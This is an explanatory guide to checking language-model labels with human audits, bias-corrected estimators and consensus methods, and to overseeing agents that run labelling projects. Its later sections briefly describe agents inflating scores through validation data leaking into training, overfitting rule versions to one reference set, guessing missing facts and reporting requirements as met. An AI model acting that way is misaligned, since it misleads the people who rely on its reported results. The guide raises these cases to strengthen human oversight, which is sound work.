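In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the model mislabelled 900 of the 3,000 most uncertain items and 220 of the other 7,000. People who relabel the 3,000 learn that the model got 30% of them wrong, but they can't use that figure to estimate the error rate in the other 7,000. If they also checked a random 300 of those, they would find about nine errors, which would put the error rate there between about 1.6% and 5.6%.

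### Drawing the audit sample

Suppose people audit 300 random items and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items audited, so 100 items give a limit of 3% and 1,000 give 0.3%. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

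An audit is much better at measuring the total error rate than at finding any particular kind of error. If 20 of the 10,000 posts use the vegetable insult, a random sample of 500 will contain one on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. If 100 posts use it, the sample will almost certainly include some.

Auditors shouldn't see the model's labels, because of the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

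The team should record the result before correcting anything. If the errors share a cause, such as a misread rule, the team can relabel every post that the rule affects. It then needs a new random sample to measure the improvement.

### Correcting an estimate

An audit can also correct a figure calculated from the model's labels, without anyone fixing the labels themselves:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

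The model's label f is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and Y is the human label. The first part averages the model's labels over all N items. The second averages the difference between the human and model labels over the n audited items.

Suppose a model marks 20% of 10,000 posts as harmful. People audit 500 of the posts at random and find that the model missed 40 harmful posts and wrongly flagged 10. The model therefore undercounted harmful posts in the audit by 30, or 6% of the 500. Adding 6 percentage points to the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

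The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s_d² / n + s_f² / N)

where s_d² is the variance of the differences and s_f² is the variance of the model's labels. Here s_d² is 0.0964 and s_f² is 0.16, which gives a margin of about 2.8 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give 26% with a margin of 3.8 points. To reach 2.8 points without the model, people would have to label about 920 posts.

Ignoring the model's errors would give an incorrect estimate of 20%, with a margin of error of only 0.8 points. Replacing the model's labels on the 500 audited posts with the human ones barely helps, because it adds only 30 harmful posts and raises the estimate to 20.3%. The correction works because it uses the errors found in the audit to adjust for likely errors in the other 9,500 posts.

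This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that also works for medians and regressions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) tested it on six scientific questions, using predictions from several kinds of machine-learning model. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Across the six questions, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by 15% to 60%. Treating the predictions as correct gave confidence intervals that missed the true value every time.

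The basic formula can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone when a label is rare and the model is inaccurate. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful, and the model mislabels 10% of all posts, mostly through false alarms. With an audit of 500 posts, the formula would have a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from the human labels alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying every model label in the formula by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the basic formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. In the main example the best value is about 0.76, which narrows the margin only from 2.8 points to 2.7.

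### How accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

Researchers often compare groups, so it matters how labelling errors are distributed between them. Suppose two forums have 5,000 posts each, and 20% of the posts on each are harmful. The model wrongly flags 125 harmless posts on one forum, perhaps because its members swear a lot, and misses 125 harmful posts on the other. It labels 97.5% of all posts correctly and gets the overall share of harmful posts exactly right. Yet its estimates for the two forums are 22.5% and 17.5%, a difference that would be highly significant in a standard test.

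*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that if a model's errors average +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in another of equal size, they cancel out overall but shift the estimated difference between the groups by δ.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even 95% accuracy allows "arbitrary bias" in such analyses. That overstates the risk for a simple comparison of two equal-sized groups, where a 5% error rate can move the difference by at most 10 percentage points, but many real differences are smaller than that.

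In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 social science labelling tasks, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with model labels, and treated the human result as correct. The table shows the best and worst of the 18 models.

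| Result with model labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where there was none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a real difference | 32% | 59% |
| Found a real difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. Labels chosen at random would score 53%, so the smallest model was hardly better than guessing. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

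Even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 did so half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between the risk of a wrong conclusion and how well human annotators agreed. This is weak evidence against a link, because they had already removed the items on which annotators disagreed, leaving many tasks with perfect agreement.

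The 31% isn't the chance that a published finding is false. Wrong conclusions were most common when the human result was close to the threshold for significance, and a second set of human labels might have reversed some of those results too. The models are also old, and better ones probably make fewer mistakes. But progress may be slow by this measure, since going from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion cut the risk only from 37% to 32%.

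The study also shows how easily a researcher could cheat. In 94% of the comparisons where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A team should therefore choose its model and prompt before seeing the results they produce, and report every combination it tried.

### Choosing items unevenly and weighting them

A simple random audit mostly checks posts that the model got right. The team can instead audit some posts at a higher rate, as long as it knows each post's chance of selection and gives more weight to posts that were less likely to be chosen.

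In the example with 2,000 flagged posts and 8,000 unflagged ones, suppose the team audits 250 of each. The model is wrong on a tenth of each group, so people find 25 false alarms and 25 missed posts. Without weights, these errors cancel out and the estimate stays at 20%. But each audited flagged post represents 8 posts, and each audited unflagged post represents 32. The weighted estimates are therefore 200 false alarms and 800 missed posts, and the corrected figure is again 26%.

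Routing alone doesn't allow this correction, because posts below the cut-off can't be selected and no weight can make up for that. The team can fix this by adding a random sample of posts from below the cut-off.

**Design-based supervised learning.** Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, built a method, known as DSL, around these known probabilities. People label a sample, and a small prediction model learns from it to estimate the human label from the language model's label and other details, such as who wrote the post. Each post then gets an adjusted value:

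Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction from a version of the small model that didn't train on that post. R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that they would label it.

Suppose a harmful post has a prediction of 0.3 and a 5% chance of being audited. If nobody audits it, its value is 0.3. If somebody does, its value is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.05 = 14.3. Neither value makes sense as a label, but the average over many possible audits is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, the correct label for a harmful post. The average would be 1 whatever the prediction, so a biased model can't bias the final estimate. Better predictions make the adjustments smaller and the estimate more precise.

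Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 data sets. On a misinformation task, a language model was 78% accurate, but the share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9 points. With 100 expert labels, DSL removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. Matching that error with expert labels alone would take about 135 of them. On a toxicity task where the model was only 57% accurate, DSL removed a bias of 35 points but was hardly more precise than the expert labels alone.

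In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) introduced confidence-driven inference, which uses the model's stated confidence to choose which items people label. As the human labels come in, a second model learns how large the errors tend to be at each level of confidence. Items with larger expected errors are more likely to be selected, but items the model labelled confidently can still be selected. The final estimate weights each human label by 1/π, where π is the item's probability of selection, and uses a tuned parameter, λ, to set how much the model's labels count.

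They tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities, using 500 human labels each time. The second column of the table shows how often an interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the true value, when the target was 90%. The last two columns show how much adding the model's labels increased the usefulness of the human ones. A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels combined with the model's were as useful as 650 human labels alone.

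| Quantity | GPT-4o alone | Gain, random choice | Gain, confidence-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 52% | −17% | 30% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 69% | −8% | 319% |
| Link between affirming words and concern about global warming | 0% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 2% | 21% | 30% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 90% | 61% | 64% |

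Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the number of human labels needed by at least a quarter. On the global warming task, GPT-4o's labels alone gave a result in the wrong direction, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task than on any other.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing items by confidence, because the random version also had no tuned λ. Choosing by confidence is also risky. If a label with a 1% chance of selection is selected and turns out to be wrong, the error counts 100 times, and a few such errors can make the estimate erratic. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen probabilities can make the estimate less precise than one from a plain random sample of human labels.

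*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that DSL and prediction-powered inference need no assumptions about a model's errors when the selection probabilities are known. If someone picks the audited posts by hand, nobody knows those probabilities, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Whether to use the model's labels at all

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways of reducing wrong conclusions, and the simplest, using human labels alone, did surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, researchers found false differences about 10% of the time. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, the rate was 30% to 38%. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%.

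DSL and confidence-driven inference also greatly reduced false findings, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mix did. Much of this is because their margins of error account for uncertainty in the model labels. An uncorrected analysis treats every model label as certain, which is partly why it finds more real differences and also why it finds so many false ones.

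Human labels alone beat the corrected methods, which is harder to explain because those methods are supposed to add information. Part of the reason may be that the data sets had at most about 10,000 items, and human labels could cover up to 70% of a data set. When people have already labelled 1,000 of 1,500 items, model labels for the other 500 can't add much.

Other tests of DSL have given mixed results. *LUCID* (2026) used it to study the steps in solutions to maths problems. With 200 expert labels, DSL's errors were less than a seventh of those from the expert labels alone, probably because 200 labels were too few for the regression on their own. DSL's advantage had disappeared by about 1,200 labels, and beyond about 2,900 the expert labels alone did slightly better for a while. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that DSL's performance depended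 on the data set, and that no obvious property of the data predicted where it would do badly.

Correcting an estimate is mathematically better justified than using raw model labels, but in a small project the corrected estimate may not be better than one based on human labels alone. A team can use the same random audit to calculate both estimates and their margins of error. It should choose in advance which one to report, so that it can't pick the more exciting result.

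### When the auditors make mistakes

All these corrections move the estimate towards the human labels, so they also reproduce any bias in those labels. If the auditors miss a tenth of the harmful posts, the corrected 26% is too low.

Many teams have two people label each audited item and ask an expert to settle disagreements. This misses items where both people made the same error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) solves this by applying the correction twice. The expert reviews a random sample of the audited items, which is more likely to include those the annotators disagreed on but gives every item some chance of selection. The expert's rulings are used to correct the annotators' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the model's.

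If the annotators agree on 450 of 500 posts, the expert might check a random 90 of those, with each counted five times. The method treats the expert's labels as correct. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative.

### Matching the method to the goal

Individual labels need to be accurate when the team acts on each one, as when a platform removes posts. PAC labelling can limit the share of wrong labels, and the team can check the result with an audit. DSL is unsuitable here because it can give a post a value such as 14.3, which the platform can't use to decide whether to remove it.

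A team that wants to know how common harmful posts are, or how two forums differ, should correct the estimate instead. Candès and colleagues intend PAC labelling to produce data sets that suit any later use, but a 5% error limit is too loose for these estimates. If 26% of posts are harmful, labels that meet the limit could give any figure from 21% to 31%. A team that has already used PAC labelling can often avoid a separate audit. If it drew its calibration items with equal probability, it can compare the human labels on those items with the model's original labels and apply the correction.

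Many cheap labels may be better for training a classifier than fewer accurate ones, as the study of hate speech on TikTok found. The human labels are then most useful as a random test set kept out of training. The team should still look for patterns in the label errors, because the classifier will learn them. If the team later uses the classifier to estimate how common harmful posts are, it will need to correct that estimate separately.

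### When to repeat the audit

A new model or prompt needs a new check even if it is as accurate as the last one. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model means choosing a pattern of errors. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) found in three data sets that the choice of measure could reverse the direction of a result. Correcting with human labels made the results valid again but widened the margins of error, and combining several models that anyone can download recovered much of the lost precision.

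This check needn't take any human time. If the posts and the codebook are the same, the team can run the new model on the posts that people have already audited and recalculate the correction. But if the team uses those posts to choose between several versions, it needs a fresh sample.

Commercial models can also change even if the team changes nothing. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe earlier research that repeated the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months. The labels varied enough to affect which results were significant. A team that relies on such a model should rerun it on the audited posts before each new batch, or switch to a downloadable model and keep a copy.

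When the codebook changes, people have to relabel the audited posts that the change affects, because the old labels follow the old rules. New data also need new human labels. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method can mislead if the texts change over time, and the same is true of any correction based on old posts.

If new posts keep arriving, the team can audit a few random posts from each batch, but small audits are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the team needs about 430 audited posts from before the change and 430 from after it. At 100 audited posts a month, collecting the second group would take more than four months.

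## When an agent runs the labelling project

When an annotation agent organises the labelling, people see only the questions it sends them, so they may never notice a bad choice it made early on. Developers can build such an agent from a coding assistant such as Claude Code, a language model that writes and runs programs.

### The Explosion workflow

Honnibal (2026), in *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, describes a workflow that the software company Explosion published in November. NER stands for named entity recognition, which means marking names and similar terms in a text and giving each one a type. It is harder than sorting whole posts, because the annotator also has to decide where each name starts and ends. The workflow runs as follows:

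1. A person asks the coding assistant for the data. A template, which is a saved project plan, keeps the agent on track while it asks what it needs to know and sets up the jobs.
2. Three to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, label all the texts.
3. A consensus algorithm combines their answers and gives every candidate name a label and a probability.
4. The agent writes rules and lists of known terms, which count as a further annotator.
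5. People answer yes-or-no questions about uncertain candidates.
6. The consensus algorithm runs again with those answers.
7. People review whatever is still uncertain, and a program writes out the finished data.

Explosion used open-weight models partly for legal reasons. According to Honnibal, most commercial providers forbid customers from training smaller models on their models' output, although OpenAI currently allows it for tasks like this one.

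The company tried the workflow on two tasks: marking tools and technologies in posts from the forum Hacker News, and marking people, organisations, products and places in news text. Before anyone answered a question, the combined labels from the models and rules were as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's on one task and better on the other, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. After 10 to 20 minutes of human work on the most uncertain examples, the data had 50% to 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's output on both tasks.

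Explosion sells the tools used in this workflow. The workflow runs on Ellf, a platform that Montani and Honnibal (2026) had launched a month earlier in *Introducing Ellf*. Ellf is free for people who work alone on their own hardware. Honnibal writes that a team can follow the steps without Ellf by giving the agent more guidance. Both data sets were small, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact percentages.

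The comparison also favours the workflow because people had corrected its labels but not GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the task where the two started level, all of the workflow's improvement came after people joined in. Spending the same 10 to 20 minutes on GPT-5.6 Sol's least certain labels might have removed many of its errors too, especially in a small data set, since that is enough time for 120 to 240 answers at five seconds each. Those 10 to 20 minutes cover only annotation, not the time needed to define the labels and read the agent's rules.

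Still, the result is a good reason to try combining cheap models before paying for an expensive one. How much a team can trust the combined labels depends on the consensus algorithm, because the algorithm's probabilities determine what people are asked.

### How the consensus algorithm works

The algorithm is a Bayesian version of a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. If a team knew the true labels, it could count each annotator's mistakes. If it knew how often each annotator made each kind of mistake, it could work out the most likely true labels. The method starts with neither and alternates between the two:

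1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often it gives each label when the true label is "tool", when it is "not a tool", and so on. This is the annotator's error pattern.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

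P(k) ∝ p_k × π₁(l₁ | k) × π₂(l₂ | k) × …

Here p_k is the estimated share of items whose true label is k, and π₁(l₁ | k) is how often annotator 1 gives l₁, its label for this item, when the true label is k. The team calculates this for every k and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Unlike a majority vote, the method gives better annotators more weight. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, one annotator who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, because 0.9/0.1 is 9 and (0.6/0.4)⁵ is about 7.6. Bayesian versions also start with an assumption about how annotators behave, so that a few items can't produce extreme estimates. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compares several of these versions.

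### When the annotators share a mistake

Multiplying the terms in the formula assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. As the earlier tests of disagreement showed, models often don't. Suppose three models decide whether each of 100 candidates is a tool, and models A and B both mistake company names for tools:

| Candidates | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 45 | Tool | Tool | Tool |
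| Tools | 5 | Tool | Tool | Not |
| Companies | 20 | Tool | Tool | Not |
| Other words | 25 | Not | Not | Not |
| Other words | 5 | Not | Not | Tool |

C is the best model, with 90 right answers, while A and B have 80 each. But A and B always agree, so the majority label is always theirs. In step 2, the method therefore estimates that A and B never make mistakes and that C is wrong on 30 candidates. Step 3 changes nothing, so the method stops, having rated the best model as the worst and marked all 20 companies as tools with a probability of 100%. Since none of them looks uncertain, no question about them reaches a person.

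Now suppose a person labels 20 candidates drawn at random. A typical draw includes four of the companies, so A and B are each wrong on four of the 20 and C is wrong on two. Half of the 20 are tools. Among the ten that aren't, A and B each say "tool" 40% of the time and C says "not" 90% of the time. Among the ten that are, A and B always say "tool" and C says "not" 10% of the time. If the team takes the error patterns from these labels alone, a candidate that A and B call a tool and C doesn't has these scores:

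- Not a tool: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072
- Tool: 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.050

The probability that it isn't a tool is 0.072 / 0.122, or 59%. The consensus label is now right for the companies, and the probability is close enough to 50% for the agent to ask a person. Twenty such candidates remain outside the sample. At five seconds each, a person could settle them all in less than two minutes.

The true figure is 80%, because 20 of the 25 candidates with this pattern are companies. The estimate is too low mainly because it still counts A and B as two annotators. If the team treats them as one, the estimate rises to 78%.

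The result depends on how the calculation uses the human labels. If the team fixes those 20 answers but estimates the error patterns from all 100 candidates, the 80 unlabelled ones outweigh them. The method would still assign a probability of about 98% that a candidate with this pattern is a tool.

Honnibal acknowledges that the method can give mixed results without reference labels, and suggests that this is why few people use it. He recommends creating some, which is quick with good annotation software. That works when at least one annotator gets the difficult cases right. If C also mistook companies for tools, the reference labels would reveal the problem, but no weighting of three identical answers could fix it. The team would need a new source of information, such as a list of company names that the agent turns into a rule. A name that every model and rule overlooks never becomes a candidate,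 so people will find it only if they happen to read the passage.

### People, rules and a model correcting one another

In the Explosion workflow, the agent writes the rules and people answer its questions. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that gives people more control over the rules. The system sorts texts by topic or attitude using rules that a person can write without programming.

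The person first groups phrases with similar meanings. For example, "agree with", "trust" and "back up" might go into a set called "support", and "not" into a set called "negation". One rule gives the label "in favour" when a support phrase appears. Another gives the label "against" when a negation comes just before a support phrase. Both rules match the sentence "I do not agree with Smith being president", so the system applies the longer one and labels the sentence as against Smith.

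The rules label the whole data set, and those labels train a small classifier. The system can then pick out three kinds of item for review: the 10% on which the classifier's top two labels are closest, the 10% on which the rules conflict most, and every item that no rule covers. A language model reads the selected items and suggests labels with reasons, more phrases for the sets, and new rules. The person decides which suggestions to accept, and the cycle starts again.

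Each part can make up for a weakness in another. A language model may recognise sarcasm that a phrase rule will misread, but it may also label similar posts inconsistently. A rule treats them alike, and anyone can read it. Items that no rule covers are especially useful because they expose gaps in the rules before anyone has guessed at a label. However, people see the model's suggested label while they review an item, which risks anchoring them to it.

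Li and colleagues compared DALL with Doccano, in which people label one item at a time, and Snorkel, in which they write rules as code. Thirty-six people in groups of nine labelled attitudes to food in 370 restaurant reviews and then worked on 10,000 short texts. DALL's users reached similar or better accuracy in much less time. But the participants all had computer science backgrounds, so the study doesn't show whether other people could write good rules. The researchers also compared DALL with GPT-3.5 Turbo labelling alone. A current model would probably do much better on sentiment than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a team should test one before building a set of rules.

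### Labelling the records of agents' work

An agent leaves a long record of its messages, commands and results. Researchers label such records to find out why agents fail, and a team that lets an agent run its labelling project needs to check that agent's record in much the same way. These records are hard to label because whether a decision matters may depend on something hundreds of pages later.

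*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of programming decisions that a user would want to check. Models drafted many of the reference labels, and people reviewed them. The table shows how often the reviewers kept the drafts.

| What the model drafted | Kept after review |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a change that AI had made to a program | 97.2% of 500 |
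| The code that carries out a requirement deleted from the instructions | 66.5% of 484 |
| Evidence for a decision in a real session | 64% of 100 |
| Type of complaint the user made about it | 74% of 100 |
| How serious the decision was | 75% of 100 |

The first task was easiest because AI had made the changes on purpose and a test had confirmed each one. The last three tasks required the model to trace a user's complaint back through a real session, averaging about 54,000 tokens. Reviewers also reworded the description of the decision in all 100 sessions, though some of these edits may only have improved the style. A team that measured how many drafts survived review on the first kind of label, then stopped reviewing the others, would leave many bad drafts in its data.

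A draft that survives review may still be wrong, because seeing it first may sway the reviewer. Second reviewers, who didn't see the first reviewers' labels, reached the same judgement 92% to 94% of the time. That is reassuring, but for the deleted requirements the second reviewers also saw the model's drafts, so both reviewers could have followed the same suggestion.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude a larger share of the work. Claude read 95 failed runs and filled in 38 fields for each, such as where the first error entered and whether anything in the record contradicted it. Its instructions were about four pages long. A pilot on 20 runs had revealed 14 places where the categories didn't fit, and the researchers revised the categories before continuing. Whenever Claude named a step in a field, it had to cite the exact place in the record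 so that a reader could check it.

The study did not measure how often Claude agreed with people using the same instructions. The closest substitute is a set of older human labels marking the step that decided the failure in 88 of the runs. The first error Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, but in only 45% of the longer, hand-built ones. Claude's label was earlier in 37 runs, which may be correct, because an error can occur well before the step that makes failure certain. It was later in 11, which is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues also report that 68 of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that agents acted on it in only seven. This finding is plausible, but it rests on Claude's labels, so a team should treat it as provisional until people have checked a sample.

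### Helping people find the error

People struggle with these records too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

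The second study compared summaries of what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the two formats, which may explain part of the gap, but the participants' comments suggest that the format mattered too. Many accepted a wrong answer because the overall process looked sensible, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

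For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the full record. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. But the published figures imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

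The ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly thought it had met got a green tick. A safer screen would list the agent's assumptions and link them to the evidence, but let the person fill in the ticks. Nobody has tested that version. The study had only 12 participants, so even the time saving is uncertain.

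Sun and colleagues tried a related idea on models, grouping the evidence in each record by what the agent was asked to do, what it did and what it reported. With the original records, three models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. Grouping the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 points. It might also help human reviewers, but the experiment didn't test them.

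### What a person still has to control

The codebook comes first. A person should approve every rule the agent writes that affects what a label means, such as "cloud services count as tools", even if it looks like a technical detail. A list of alternative spellings needs only a quick check. A person should also approve the goal. In one of Sun and colleagues' trials, a plan listed both accuracy and recall as targets, with no priority between them. A review step made the agent ask which mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. Without that step, the agent didn't ask.

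The agent also shouldn't choose all the items that people check. It will naturally send the ones it finds uncertain, which leaves out mistakes like the 20 companies. One project template in Ellf's *Directory* has a person label a mixture of disagreements and random records without seeing the models' answers, which takes about an hour. The random records can serve as the audit sample. A person should draw them and keep the labels where the agent can't read them. In another of Sun and colleagues' trials, examples derived from the validation data had entered the training data, so the score rose without real improvement.

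Before the agent starts, the team should also decide when the work will be finished by setting a target and a limit on human time. An agent can revise its rules dozens of times in an afternoon and stop at the best score. Suppose it writes ten versions that are each right on 90% of posts and tests them all on the same 100 reference labels. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will score about 94% or 95% by luck. The team should therefore test the final version once on fresh labels.

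Finally, the team needs a record of who or what decided each label. It should store each model's answer, the rules that applied, the version of the codebook, any human answer and whether that person had seen a suggestion. Otherwise nobody can trace the effect of a later change. In DALL, for example, when two matching rules have the same length, the newer one applies, so adding a rule can change labels that an older rule had set.

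The record should also show when no person or model chose a label. Wang and colleagues used a text search to find that 26 of 58 runs in a public collection had ended when a content filter blocked the agent in charge. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The people who labelled those runs blamed an agent other than the blocked one for 21 of the failures. A labelling script could similarly fill in "not harmful" whenever a model fails to reply, so it should leave those labels blank and send the posts to a person.
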